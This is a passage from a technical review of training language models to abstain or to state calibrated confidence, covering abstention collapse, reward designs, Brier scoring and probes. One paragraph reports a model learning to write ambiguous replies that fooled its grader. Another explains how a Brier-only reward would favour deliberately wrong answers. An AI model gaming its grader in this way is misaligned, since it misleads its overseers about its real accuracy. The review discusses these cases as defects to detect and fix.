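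The 7B version of the model was more cautious from the start. When it could abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it was able to answer. It still collapsed by step 10, and its chance of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. Its median chance of answering ended at 1.0, but the mean was 0.65 because it still abstained on many easy questions. The recovery fits the prediction of a long but temporary plateau, but this was a single run, and few developers would wait thousands of steps for a model to recover.

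These experiments are strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but they don't show how often it occurs in practice. Both models come from one family, and the researchers built the training mixture to meet the first condition. They didn't test models that write "I don't know" in their own words. The figure of ten steps also depends on settings such as the learning rate.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

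TruthRL used the same kind of reward, and its model still answered many questions. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL set L = 1, where the intended threshold is already one half. They also suggest that its training questions, which came with retrieved documents, were probably easy enough that answering gave a higher average reward than abstaining. They note that a rising average reward is no evidence against a collapse, because the average reward also rises during a collapse.

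The argument about easy questions is uncertain. On Wei and colleagues' tests, untrained Llama 3.1 8B gave more wrong answers than correct ones even with documents, so answering lost points at L = 1. The training questions may have been easier than the test questions. But the Llama model in *KARL* also started with more wrong answers than correct ones, and it collapsed completely only with the smallest batches. So the three conditions seem to make a collapse possible but not certain. Real models may separate easy questions from hard ones better than the simplified model can, which would let them keep answering the easy ones.

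### Fixes that don't address the cause

Dropping the division by the standard deviation restores the intended threshold, but the experiments above show that a model can still collapse. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied, weakens along with the other forces as the model approaches total abstention.

Some training systems discard groups in which every reply has the same reward and sample replacements. In the analysis by Che and colleagues, this weakens the KL penalty per sampled reply but doesn't change how far the reward moves the model per reply. The penalty applies once per step, and each step now takes far more replies. With groups of eight and a 0.1% answer rate, the penalty is 125 times weaker per reply.

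Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would help in principle, because total abstention would then incur an infinite penalty. In the opening example, however, with β = 0.01, a model that originally answered 88% of questions would end up answering only about 0.4%. This would leave some answers to learn from, but hardly any useful coverage.

### Penalizing abstention when a reply was correct

*KARL* attributes the model's tendency to abstain on everything to groups of replies that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common type of group that affected how often the model abstains, and they always push it toward abstaining. *KARL* addresses this by making the reward depend on whether any of the eight replies in a group is correct.

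| Group | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct reply | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct reply | – | 1 | −1 |

In a group with one correct answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers, the advantage of abstaining falls from +0.71 under the L = 1 reward to −0.38. Questions the model can answer therefore train it to answer, which counteracts the push towards abstaining from the hard questions.

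Groups with no correct reply still push the model towards abstaining, so the training has two stages. In stage one, half the questions use the binary reward, so groups without a correct reply have no effect and the model can improve its answers first. The other half use the new reward, so the model still abstains sometimes. Stage two starts halfway through training and uses the new reward for every question. The next table shows how the share of binary-reward questions in stage one affected Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

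| Binary share | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 22 | −6 |
| 25% | 42.4% | 22.1% | 35.5% | 20 | −24 |
| 50% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26 | −7 |
| 75% | 39.3% | 13.7% | 47.0% | 26 | −2 |
| 100% | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 11 | −78 |

The new reward avoided a collapse even without the binary questions. Adding them mainly raised the number of correct answers, which helps at L = 1 but not clearly at L = 3. When stage one used only binary questions, the model stopped abstaining altogether. Stage two then had no abstentions to reward, so the model never started abstaining again.

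As in labelling, the "any reply correct" rule counts lucky guesses as knowledge, which lowers the threshold for answering. If seven replies in a group answer and one abstains, the advantages, averaged over the possible results, favour answering whenever p is above about 22%. That threshold corresponds to an L of only about 0.3.

The number of replies per question also affects how often the model abstains. With groups of four, it abstained on 57% of questions and got only 32% right, because four attempts often didn't include a correct answer it could have given. *REIN* applies the same rule to groups of sixteen and notes that the resulting boundary depends on the model's current state, the group size and the sampling settings. A developer who wants a higher threshold should use the share of correct answers, as Pan and colleagues do in TIAR, so that one lucky guess in eight doesn't reverse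 the signal.

### Tying the reward to earlier success

AWA-RL, the method in *To Answer or to Abstain*, adds one setting to the 1 − p reward for abstaining, where p is the model's success rate on the question before abstention training. The basic reward becomes

1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is at most 1. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering pays when p is above 1 − p^γ. The threshold is 50% at γ = 1 and about 25% at γ = 0.2. On a question with p = 0.3, lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 reduces the reward for abstaining from 0.70 to 0.21.

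AWA-RL also compares the abstention rate in each batch with the rate expected from the values of p. If the model abstains too often, the reward for abstaining falls, reaching −1 when it abstains on everything. If it abstains too rarely, the reward rises. This should stop a drift towards total abstention, but it has to act early, because once every reply in a group abstains, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, even if that reward is −1.

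The table compares results for fixed rewards and AWA-RL, averaged over three tests. Some models started reinforcement learning directly, and others first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Fixed, 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| | AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 32% | 32% | 36% | 0 |
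| | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 46% | 30% | 25% | 16 |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed, 0.2 | 49% | 27% | 24% | 22 |
| | Fixed, 0.4 | 47% | 19% | 34% | 28 |
| | AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 27 |
| | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 53% | 28% | 19% | 25 |

AWA-RL made a large difference for the model without fine-tuning, which collapsed with a fixed reward. After fine-tuning, neither reward caused a collapse, and the best scores with each were about the same. Teaching the model to do the task first may therefore be enough to prevent collapse, and it is simpler than adjusting the reward. The comparison covers only one model and one kind of task.

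### Changing the training questions

Adding easier questions can remove the first condition for a collapse, but it takes many of them when the penalty is high. In the opening example, answering everything breaks even at L = 4.5 only if about 82% of the training questions are easy, compared with about 38% at L = 1.

If too many training questions are easy, the model abstains too rarely instead. When *KARL* used only questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the trained model abstained on 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong, because it had seen too few questions that called for abstention. For a high penalty, raising L gradually, as Bottman and Oblomkov do, is therefore more practical.

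Adding unanswerable questions to the training set is riskier. *To Answer or to Abstain* tried this with the binary reward. The model that had not been fine-tuned beforehand abstained on 6% of test questions when unanswerable ones made up 10% of the training set, and on 52% when they made up 30%. Its correct answers fell from 48% to 31%. The fine-tuned model hardly abstained at any of these shares of unanswerable questions.

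Che and colleagues prefer to remove the third condition. They have the model answer every training question and report its confidence, and they leave the decision to abstain until after training.

### What to log during training

Besides comparing the model's success rate with the answer threshold, the developer should set aside, before training, a few hundred questions that the model almost always gets right. The developer should start checking the following quantities within the first ten training steps.

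| Quantity | Sign of a collapse |
|---|---|
| Average reward and coverage | Reward rises towards 0 from below while coverage falls |
| Coverage on the easy questions | It falls along with coverage on hard ones |
| Accuracy on the easy questions when forced to answer | It stays high while coverage falls |
| Share of groups with only wrong answers and abstentions | These groups greatly outnumber groups with a correct answer |
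| Share of groups with only abstentions | It approaches 100% |
| Gradients of the reward and the KL penalty | Both approach 0 while the model abstains |

Forcing a model to answer every question shows whether it has lost knowledge or only learned to abstain. If its accuracy on these forced answers is lower than before training, the training has damaged the answers themselves, and changing the reward for abstaining may not repair them.

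The developer should also read some of the replies. *KARL* reports that when the only grader was a language model that sorted replies into correct, wrong and abstaining, the trained model learned to write ambiguous replies. The grader counted these as correct if they included the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for errors. The developer can close this loophole by first detecting abstentions by fixed phrases, then sending only the remaining replies to the grader.

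If coverage on the easy questions starts to fall sharply, the developer should stop the run, go back to a checkpoint from before the fall, and change the reward or the questions. Continuing from a collapsed model is likely to waste thousands of steps, because almost none of its replies contain an answer to reward.

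## Training the model to report its confidence and setting the threshold afterwards

A model trained this way always answers and reports its confidence, such as "3 July, confidence 4%" when someone asks for Kalai's birthday. Software compares the confidence with the answer threshold and shows the user either the date or "I don't know". The model can't learn to abstain on everything, because abstaining isn't an option during training. The same model can be used for people with different penalties for wrong answers, because the software can set a different threshold for each.

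The software still has the answers it withholds, so a developer can grade them to measure over-abstention. But if someone runs the model without the software, the model guesses on every question.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt instead

One model can also handle several penalties if the prompt states the threshold and training teaches the model to follow it. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried this by drawing a random threshold for each training problem, putting it in the prompt, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold, even at zero, where it should always have answered. The researchers attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once, and switched to training the model to state its confidence.

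*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause. Most groups of replies in this kind of training contain only one or two different rewards. In those groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so the model gets the same signal whether the prompt asks for 10% confidence or 90%.

Their method, RLEC, drops the division. The penalty then becomes very large at high thresholds, so RLEC gradually scales down both the penalty and the reward for those prompts during training. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points at the start of training and 0.9 at the end, while a correct answer gains 1 point at the start and 0.1 at the end. The ratio of penalty to reward stays at 9 to 1, so the threshold stays at 90%.

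RLEC made Qwen3-4B respond to the confidence threshold stated in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, average abstention over eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. This is an advance, but 81% is below the stated 90%. With the matching penalty of L = 9 for a wrong answer, a model with that accuracy would score higher by never answering.

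Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two designs on Qwen3-14B. For the first, they trained the model by reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt, again without the division. For the second, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a selector, a fine-tuned copy that reads a question and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The table gives averages for thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which appeared in the reinforcement learning. At threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t points, a wrong one loses t, and a model that never answers scores 0.

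| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | TriviaQA: score per 100 | Natural Questions: score per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in prompt, no training | 79% | 43% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Threshold in prompt, matching penalty | 28% | 22% | 0.9 | −2.3 |
| Threshold in prompt, fixed penalty | 46% | 31% | −2.7 | −7.7 |
| Original model's own check, calibrated | 20% | 23% | 2.4 | −3.1 |
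| Trained selector, calibrated | 31% | 15% | 4.2 | −1.2 |

The selector did best on both tests, and its three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for twelve runs of reinforcement learning. The advantage of a matching penalty over a fixed one varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance. The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, while RLEC used 30,000, so the comparison doesn't show what the prompt-based design could achieve with more training.

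An external cut-off also guarantees consistency because, as Moon notes, raising it can never increase coverage if the confidence scores are fixed. Moon also trained a version of OLMo 3 on four thresholds given in the prompt. It answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its decisions didn't match the training rule closely enough to pass a test Moon had set in advance.

### The Brier score

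A stated confidence is useful only if training gives the model a reason to make it accurate. Most methods use the **Brier score**:

Brier score = (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose the model's true chance of being correct is 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Score if correct | Score if wrong | Average score |
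|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Claiming certainty gives a perfect score 70% of the time, but the other 30% cost so much that the average is worse than for a report of 0.7. In general, if the true chance is q,

average Brier score = q × (1 − q) + (c − q)²

The second term is zero only when c equals q, so the accurate report is always the best one. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The square is essential because scoring by the plain distance between c and y would teach the model to exaggerate. When q is 0.7, a report of 0.7 would average 0.42 and a report of 1.0 only 0.30.

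Wu and colleagues derived the same score from the penalties for wrong answers. Imagine users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that reports 0.7 answers the 70% of users whose thresholds are lower and abstains for the rest. For a user with threshold t, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which makes answering worthwhile above t. Averaged over all users, a correct answer with a report of 0.7 earns 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49. These are exactly the values of

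reward = y − (c − y)²

So a model trained on this reward prepares for every penalty at once, and no particular threshold has to appear in the prompt.

### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3 to state its confidence, with the model's measured accuracy as the target.

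In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the reward above for reinforcement learning and called the method RLCR. The model reasons about the question, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence. The reward is 0.99 for a correct answer at 90% confidence, −0.81 for a wrong answer at 90%, and −0.01 for a wrong answer at 10%.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six datasets not used in training, including TriviaQA, SimpleQA and mathematics problems.

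The table includes two measures of confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The classifier is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

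| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lost almost no accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. Much of the improvement in calibration comes from correcting general overconfidence. A model that reported 62% for every answer would also have almost no calibration error, and its Brier score would be 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR also learned to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, though far from perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.69.

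On the other datasets, confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average, so a 75% cut-off there may let through answers with less than a 75% chance of being right. But the AUROC hardly fell, and developers can correct confidence scores much more easily when the scores rank answers well.

RLCR also worked on mathematics, but its advantage was smaller. The model got 72.7% right, compared with 72.9% for the binary reward, and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier had the same calibration error as RLCR and a higher AUROC on these problems, 0.78 compared with 0.67. On five datasets outside mathematics, RLCR was better calibrated than the classifier.

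The reward accounts for most of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the binary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without this analysis had an error of 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the same reward, but only on mathematics. On very hard competition problems, its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.90. On SimpleQA, where it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, which suggests that some of the skill carries over to facts. Its calibration error was 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but higher than Grok-4's 0.31, although Wu and colleagues describe it as comparable to both.

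This transfer is still too weak for abstention. With a cut-off of 50%, the system made the wrong decision on 46% of SimpleQA questions, either showing a wrong answer or withholding a correct one. Since only 5.8% of its answers were correct, it must have shown wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions. At L = 1, it would have done far better by never answering.

### Why the reward must also pay for correct answers

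Training a model on the Brier score alone would teach it to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose its best answer to a hard question has a 30% chance of being correct. If it gives that answer and reports 30% confidence, its average Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it gives an obviously wrong answer and reports 0% confidence, its score is a perfect 0. The table gives the average reward for each choice, with the Brier score counted as a loss.

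| Reward | Best answer, 30% confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | −0.21 | **0** |
| Correctness, weight 1, and Brier score | **0.09** | 0 |
| Correctness, weight 2, and Brier score | **0.39** | 0 |
| Correctness, weight 1, and logarithmic score | −0.31 | **0** |

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit, so a correctness reward of 1 can't always outweigh it. Damani and colleagues prove that a correctness reward of 1 is enough for the Brier score. If the model accurately reports its chance q of being correct, its average reward is q², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

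Che and colleagues argue that the weight must be greater than 1. With weight w, each unit increase in the chance of being correct raises the average reward by

w − 1 + 2c

At w = 1 this is 2c, which is close to zero when the model reports very low confidence, so training barely encourages it to find a better answer. At a confidence of 2%, improving the answer adds 26 times as much reward with a weight of 2 as with a weight of 1. The two results don't conflict, because Damani and colleagues prove which reply gets the highest reward, whereas Che and colleagues calculate how strongly training pushes the model towards it. In theory, reporting accurate confidence is best at any weight, so a developer has little reason to keep the weight at exactly 1.

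Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, object to adding the two rewards together. They prove, under some assumptions about how confidence relates to correctness, that in an overconfident model the changes that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for calibration. A deliberately wrong answer therefore gains nothing, whatever the weights. DCPO compares the confidence with both the correctness of the single reply and the share of correct replies in the group. If 3 of 8 replies are correct, that share is 0.375, which is a steadier target than the zero or one given to each reply.

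On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO was as accurate as with ordinary GRPO and beat RLCR by 4.3%. Its calibration error was 0.128, down from 0.435 before training. The effect of a combined reward on accuracy seems to vary, though. RLCR lost less than one point in both of Damani and colleagues' main comparisons, and Wu and colleagues' model got 39.5% of the hard competition problems right, compared with 36.1% after training on correctness alone. A developer can start with the simpler combined reward and separate the two parts if accuracy falls.

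### Results on the questions that caused the collapse

Che and colleagues tested confidence reporting on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had made Qwen2.5 abstain on everything. They gave correctness a weight of 2 and kept the penalty of L = 4.5, which puts the confidence cut-off at 82%. In three runs with the 1.5B model, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

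These results support the explanation of the collapse, since the model kept answering once abstention was no longer a possible reply. But Che and colleagues measured confidence with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden state after it had read the question, rather than asking the model to state it. They attribute the lower coverage at 1.5B to the probe, which still withheld answers to about a fifth of the easy questions. RLCR shows that training can improve confidence stated in words, but Damani and colleagues didn't train on a mixture designed to cause a collapse. Nobody has yet shown in one experiment that stated confidence works under those conditions.

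### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gives a reason to doubt models' stated confidence. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by 0.16 AUROC on average. The probabilities of the answer tokens showed no such gap.

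Stated confidence seems to include a willingness to stand by an answer that has little to do with whether the answer is right. Abstention could follow stated confidence closely even if that confidence measured only correctness, because models may abstain when their confidence is low. To test this explanation, Kumaran took four models that answer without a reasoning step and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

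Hidden states showed the same pattern. Right after Gemma 4 31B had answered, and before any mention of abstaining, a probe could predict whether it would later abstain (AUROC 0.94). A probe predicting whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

This is a serious objection to putting a cut-off on the stated confidence of an ordinary model. It is weaker against RLCR, which rewards the model for stating confidence that matches its correctness. Even after that training, the comparison with token probabilities is mixed. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model trained with the binary reward had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. On the other datasets, they had 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. A developer should therefore measure the AUROC for correctness on fresh questions. Checking that confidence agrees with abstention is uninformative in this design, because the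 software produces that agreement automatically.

Token probabilities can also enter the reward directly. In CalibraRL, Zhang and colleagues subtract half the Brier score of the average token probability from a reward of 1 or −1. A wrong answer receives about −1.41 at 90% confidence and about −1.05 at 30%. The method lowered calibration error by 30.8% on average. CalibraRL is a hybrid, because the model still decides whether to abstain and no cut-off is set afterwards.

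### Matching confidence to consistency

In some work, the aim is for stated confidence to match how consistently the model answers. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, call their method RLMF. The model attaches a confidence to each sentence, and the training compares it with how well that sentence agrees with other sampled replies. The model also predicts what share of its confidences will match. For replies whose confidences match better than the group's average, RLMF multiplies that part of the advantage by

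2 − (predicted share − actual share)²

The factor ranges from 1 for the worst possible prediction to 2 for a perfect one. If the model predicts 80% and the actual share is 50%, the factor is 1.91. Training therefore favours replies in which the model judged its own performance accurately. Liu and colleagues report that confidence matched consistency up to 63% better than with standard reinforcement learning.

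For abstention, this target has the same weakness as entropy-based labels, because a wrong answer that the model gives every time gets high confidence. RLMF includes smaller rewards for correctness and for calibration against the true answers, which should reduce the problem. A developer who mainly wants a reliable cut-off should make calibration against the true answers the main target.

### Reading the probability of a special token

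The probability that a model gives to a special token can serve as its confidence, in place of a number that it writes. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on responses that began with one of two new tokens, one for declining and one for responding. The software reads the probability of the declining token before the model writes its response. If the probability is above a cut-off, the software inserts that token, and the model usually then declines. Moving the cut-off changes how often the model declines, and this requires no retraining. The method also needs neither a second call to the model nor a finished answer.

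In ordinary relabelling, a model that can't tell similar questions apart abstains on all of them if most are labelled "I don't know". A separate token could help because it lets the developer choose a different cut-off. If the labels come from grading one sampled reply per question, the token's probability should approximate the chance of a wrong answer. At L = 3, the system would then abstain whenever that probability is above 25%.

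Jain and colleagues didn't test this use. Their main training data mixed safety refusals with incomplete questions and requests the model couldn't fulfil, and a second set covered events after Llama 3's training data ended. None of the labels depended on which facts the model could recall. They showed that refusal categories with separate tokens can be controlled separately, so a developer could make a model abstain more often without also causing more safety refusals.

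The tokens also helped the model choose which questions to decline. Jain and colleagues trained models with and without them on data that included some answerable questions resembling the declined ones. The model with the tokens had a better trade-off between declining the questions it should and declining others by mistake.

### Setting the cut-off

The answer threshold gives the cut-off directly only if the confidence is accurate on the questions users ask. The developer therefore needs graded questions of that kind, separate from the training set, to correct the confidence first. Terven and colleagues used 500 TriviaQA questions to fit

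corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × z + b))

Here z is how strongly the selector favours "True" over "False" when it judges an answer, and a and b are the fitted numbers. When a is positive, the fit changes the confidences but not their order, so it can't correct a model that ranks its answers badly.

The correction worked on TriviaQA but not on Natural Questions. At a cut-off of 85%, at most 15% of the answers should be wrong. The actual share was 11% on TriviaQA and 34% on Natural Questions. Strict grading caused part of the gap. A review of 150 replies found 40 correct ones that exact matching had marked wrong. After the researchers corrected those labels, the selector's average score on Natural Questions was still slightly below zero. A developer should repeat the correction for each new subject or type of question.

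Small samples can make a cut-off look safer than it is. If 20 answers lie above the cut-off and all are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer sets a maximum error rate, corrects the stated confidences, and chooses a cut-off with a statistical certificate that accounts for the number of graded questions. The system passes questions below the cut-off to a person.

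The developer should also grade the answers just above the cut-off separately, because overall accuracy can be high even when those answers lower the score. Suppose L = 3 and the system shows 80 answers. It has very high confidence in 60 of them, and 57 of those are correct. It has about 80% confidence in the other 20, but only 10 of those are correct. Overall accuracy is 84%, well above the 75% threshold, yet the 20 less confident answers lower the score by 20 points. Raising the cut-off to exclude them increases the total score from 28 to 48.

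## Using the model's internal signals as the training target

Grading a model's replies gives noisy labels, but the model's hidden states already separate many of the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. A developer can therefore train the model to abstain when this internal signal predicts a wrong answer, or use the signal to clean up the graded labels.

The idea goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which argued that models have fairly good information about which questions they can answer.

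### How a probe works

To build a probe, the developer asks the model several thousand questions, grades the replies, and saves the hidden state at the last token of each question. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that best predict the grades from the hidden state x:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = w · x + b

The language model doesn't change. The probe predicts a correct answer when z is positive, so the points where z = 0 form a flat boundary between "known" and "unknown". A question's distance from this boundary is z divided by the length of w.

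Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, a question whose hidden state is (3, 4) has z = 20 and lies 4 units inside the known side. A question at (1, 0.6) has z = 0.4 and lies 0.08 units from the boundary. The probe gives it a 60% chance of a correct answer, slightly above the 50% it gives at the boundary.

Training a probe still requires graded replies, but one lucky guess hardly affects weights fitted to thousands of questions. The probe learns whatever separates correct replies from incorrect ones, which may be how easily the model recalls an answer rather than whether the answer is true.

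### Training only on the clear cases

An and colleagues' method, GeoDe, uses a probe to choose training examples. They fitted the probe to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and applied it to the rest of the training set. For the tenth of questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, close to chance. They call this region, where known and unknown questions overlap, the gray zone.

GeoDe keeps only the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary and weights them equally. It trains the model to give the correct answer to questions on the known side and to say "I don't know" to those on the unknown side. One version reads the hidden state before the model answers, and another reads it afterward.

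The next table compares GeoDe with R-Tuning. The score, out of 100, combines answering known questions with abstaining on unknown ones. SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

| Model | Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| | GeoDe, before answer | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| | GeoDe, after answer | 76.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 | 31.2 |
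| Qwen3-8B | R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| | GeoDe, before answer | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| | GeoDe, after answer | 75.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |

GeoDe did better in every comparison, by 2 to 6 points with Llama and by 0.5 to 3 points with Qwen. Distance from the boundary seems to matter. When the researchers trained Qwen on the nearest quarter of the questions instead of the farthest, its TriviaQA score fell from 77.6 to 73.2. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% left too few examples and lowered the score to 68.1.

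It is less clear that the hidden states are essential. An and colleagues also tried a simpler filter, which keeps only questions with ten correct samples or none. It scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, between the two versions of GeoDe, and on Natural Questions it tied with the version that reads the state after the answer. An and colleagues call this sampling method inferior, but it achieved about half of GeoDe's best gain on TriviaQA. The probe's main advantage may be that it needs less computation, since the version that reads the state before the answer can sort new questions without generating any replies.

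The combined score also hides a trade-off. In another test, the model read documents that contained the answer. The "probe labels" row shows a model trained on the probe's labels without discarding the gray zone.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 61% | 12% | 27% | 49 | 26 |
| Probe labels, before answer | 67% | 13% | 20% | 54 | 28 |
| GeoDe, before answer | 52% | 9% | 39% | 42 | 24 |
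| GeoDe, after answer | 56% | 9% | 35% | 47 | 28 |

GeoDe made the fewest errors but lost more correct answers than R-Tuning, so it scored lower at L = 1. When the researchers added distracting documents, GeoDe beat R-Tuning at both penalties. The probe labels scored highest at L = 1 in both tests.

GeoDe sets its boundary where the probe predicts a 50% chance of being correct, which suits a penalty of L = 1. For another penalty, a developer could move the boundary to z = ln L, because P(correct) exceeds L ÷ (1 + L) exactly when z exceeds ln L. At L = 3, the boundary would be at z = 1.10. An and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if the probe's probabilities were accurate.

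### Other ways to train on internal signals

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) applied probes to individual claims in long answers. They had a model write ten biographies of each person, removed the claims that the probe classified as false, and trained the model on what remained. If no claims remained, they trained the model to abstain. The share of correct claims in Mistral 7B's new biographies rose from 30% to 77%, and its abstention rate rose from 1% to 29%. The biographies also shrank from 63 claims to about 11.

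When the same biographies were filtered against reference documents, only 70% of the trained model's claims were correct, although the training data contained fewer false claims. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know can make its other answers less accurate. But a control that chose claims at random reached 53%, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on the probe.

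Token probabilities are even easier to obtain. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) calculated the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. They replaced the lowest-scoring answers with "I'm not sure" and kept the model's other answers as targets, so they needed no answer key for the training questions. On six models with up to 8 billion parameters, they found no detectable difference between this method and training on graded labels at about the same coverage. The published figures imply that, after training, Llama 3.1 8B answered about 32% of questions correctly, got 6% wrong and abstained on 62%, compared with 56% correct and 44% wrong before training.

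This method's weakness is that it keeps confident errors as training targets. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions received a wrong answer that the signal failed to flag. That figure must come from a setting with much higher coverage, since less than 8% of questions received a wrong answer in the main comparison.

A probe can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to find doubtful claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. The model then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each claim, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections. Retracting a claim resembles abstention, but it happens after the model has made the claim.

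The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model writing more accurately without revision. The rest came from revising claims while the model wrote, with 32 attempts at each revision. The untrained model with the same monitoring produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations. Using probes for the reward cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

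### Why a model answers despite the signal

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and abstaining. They measured the decision just before the first token of the reply:

margin = logit of the best answering token − logit of the best abstaining token

A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Abstaining tokens are those that begin phrases such as "don't know" or "insufficient evidence", and all other tokens count as answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B gave the top answering token a logit 3.25 higher than the top abstaining token's. This margin made the answering token about 26 (e^3.25) times as probable.

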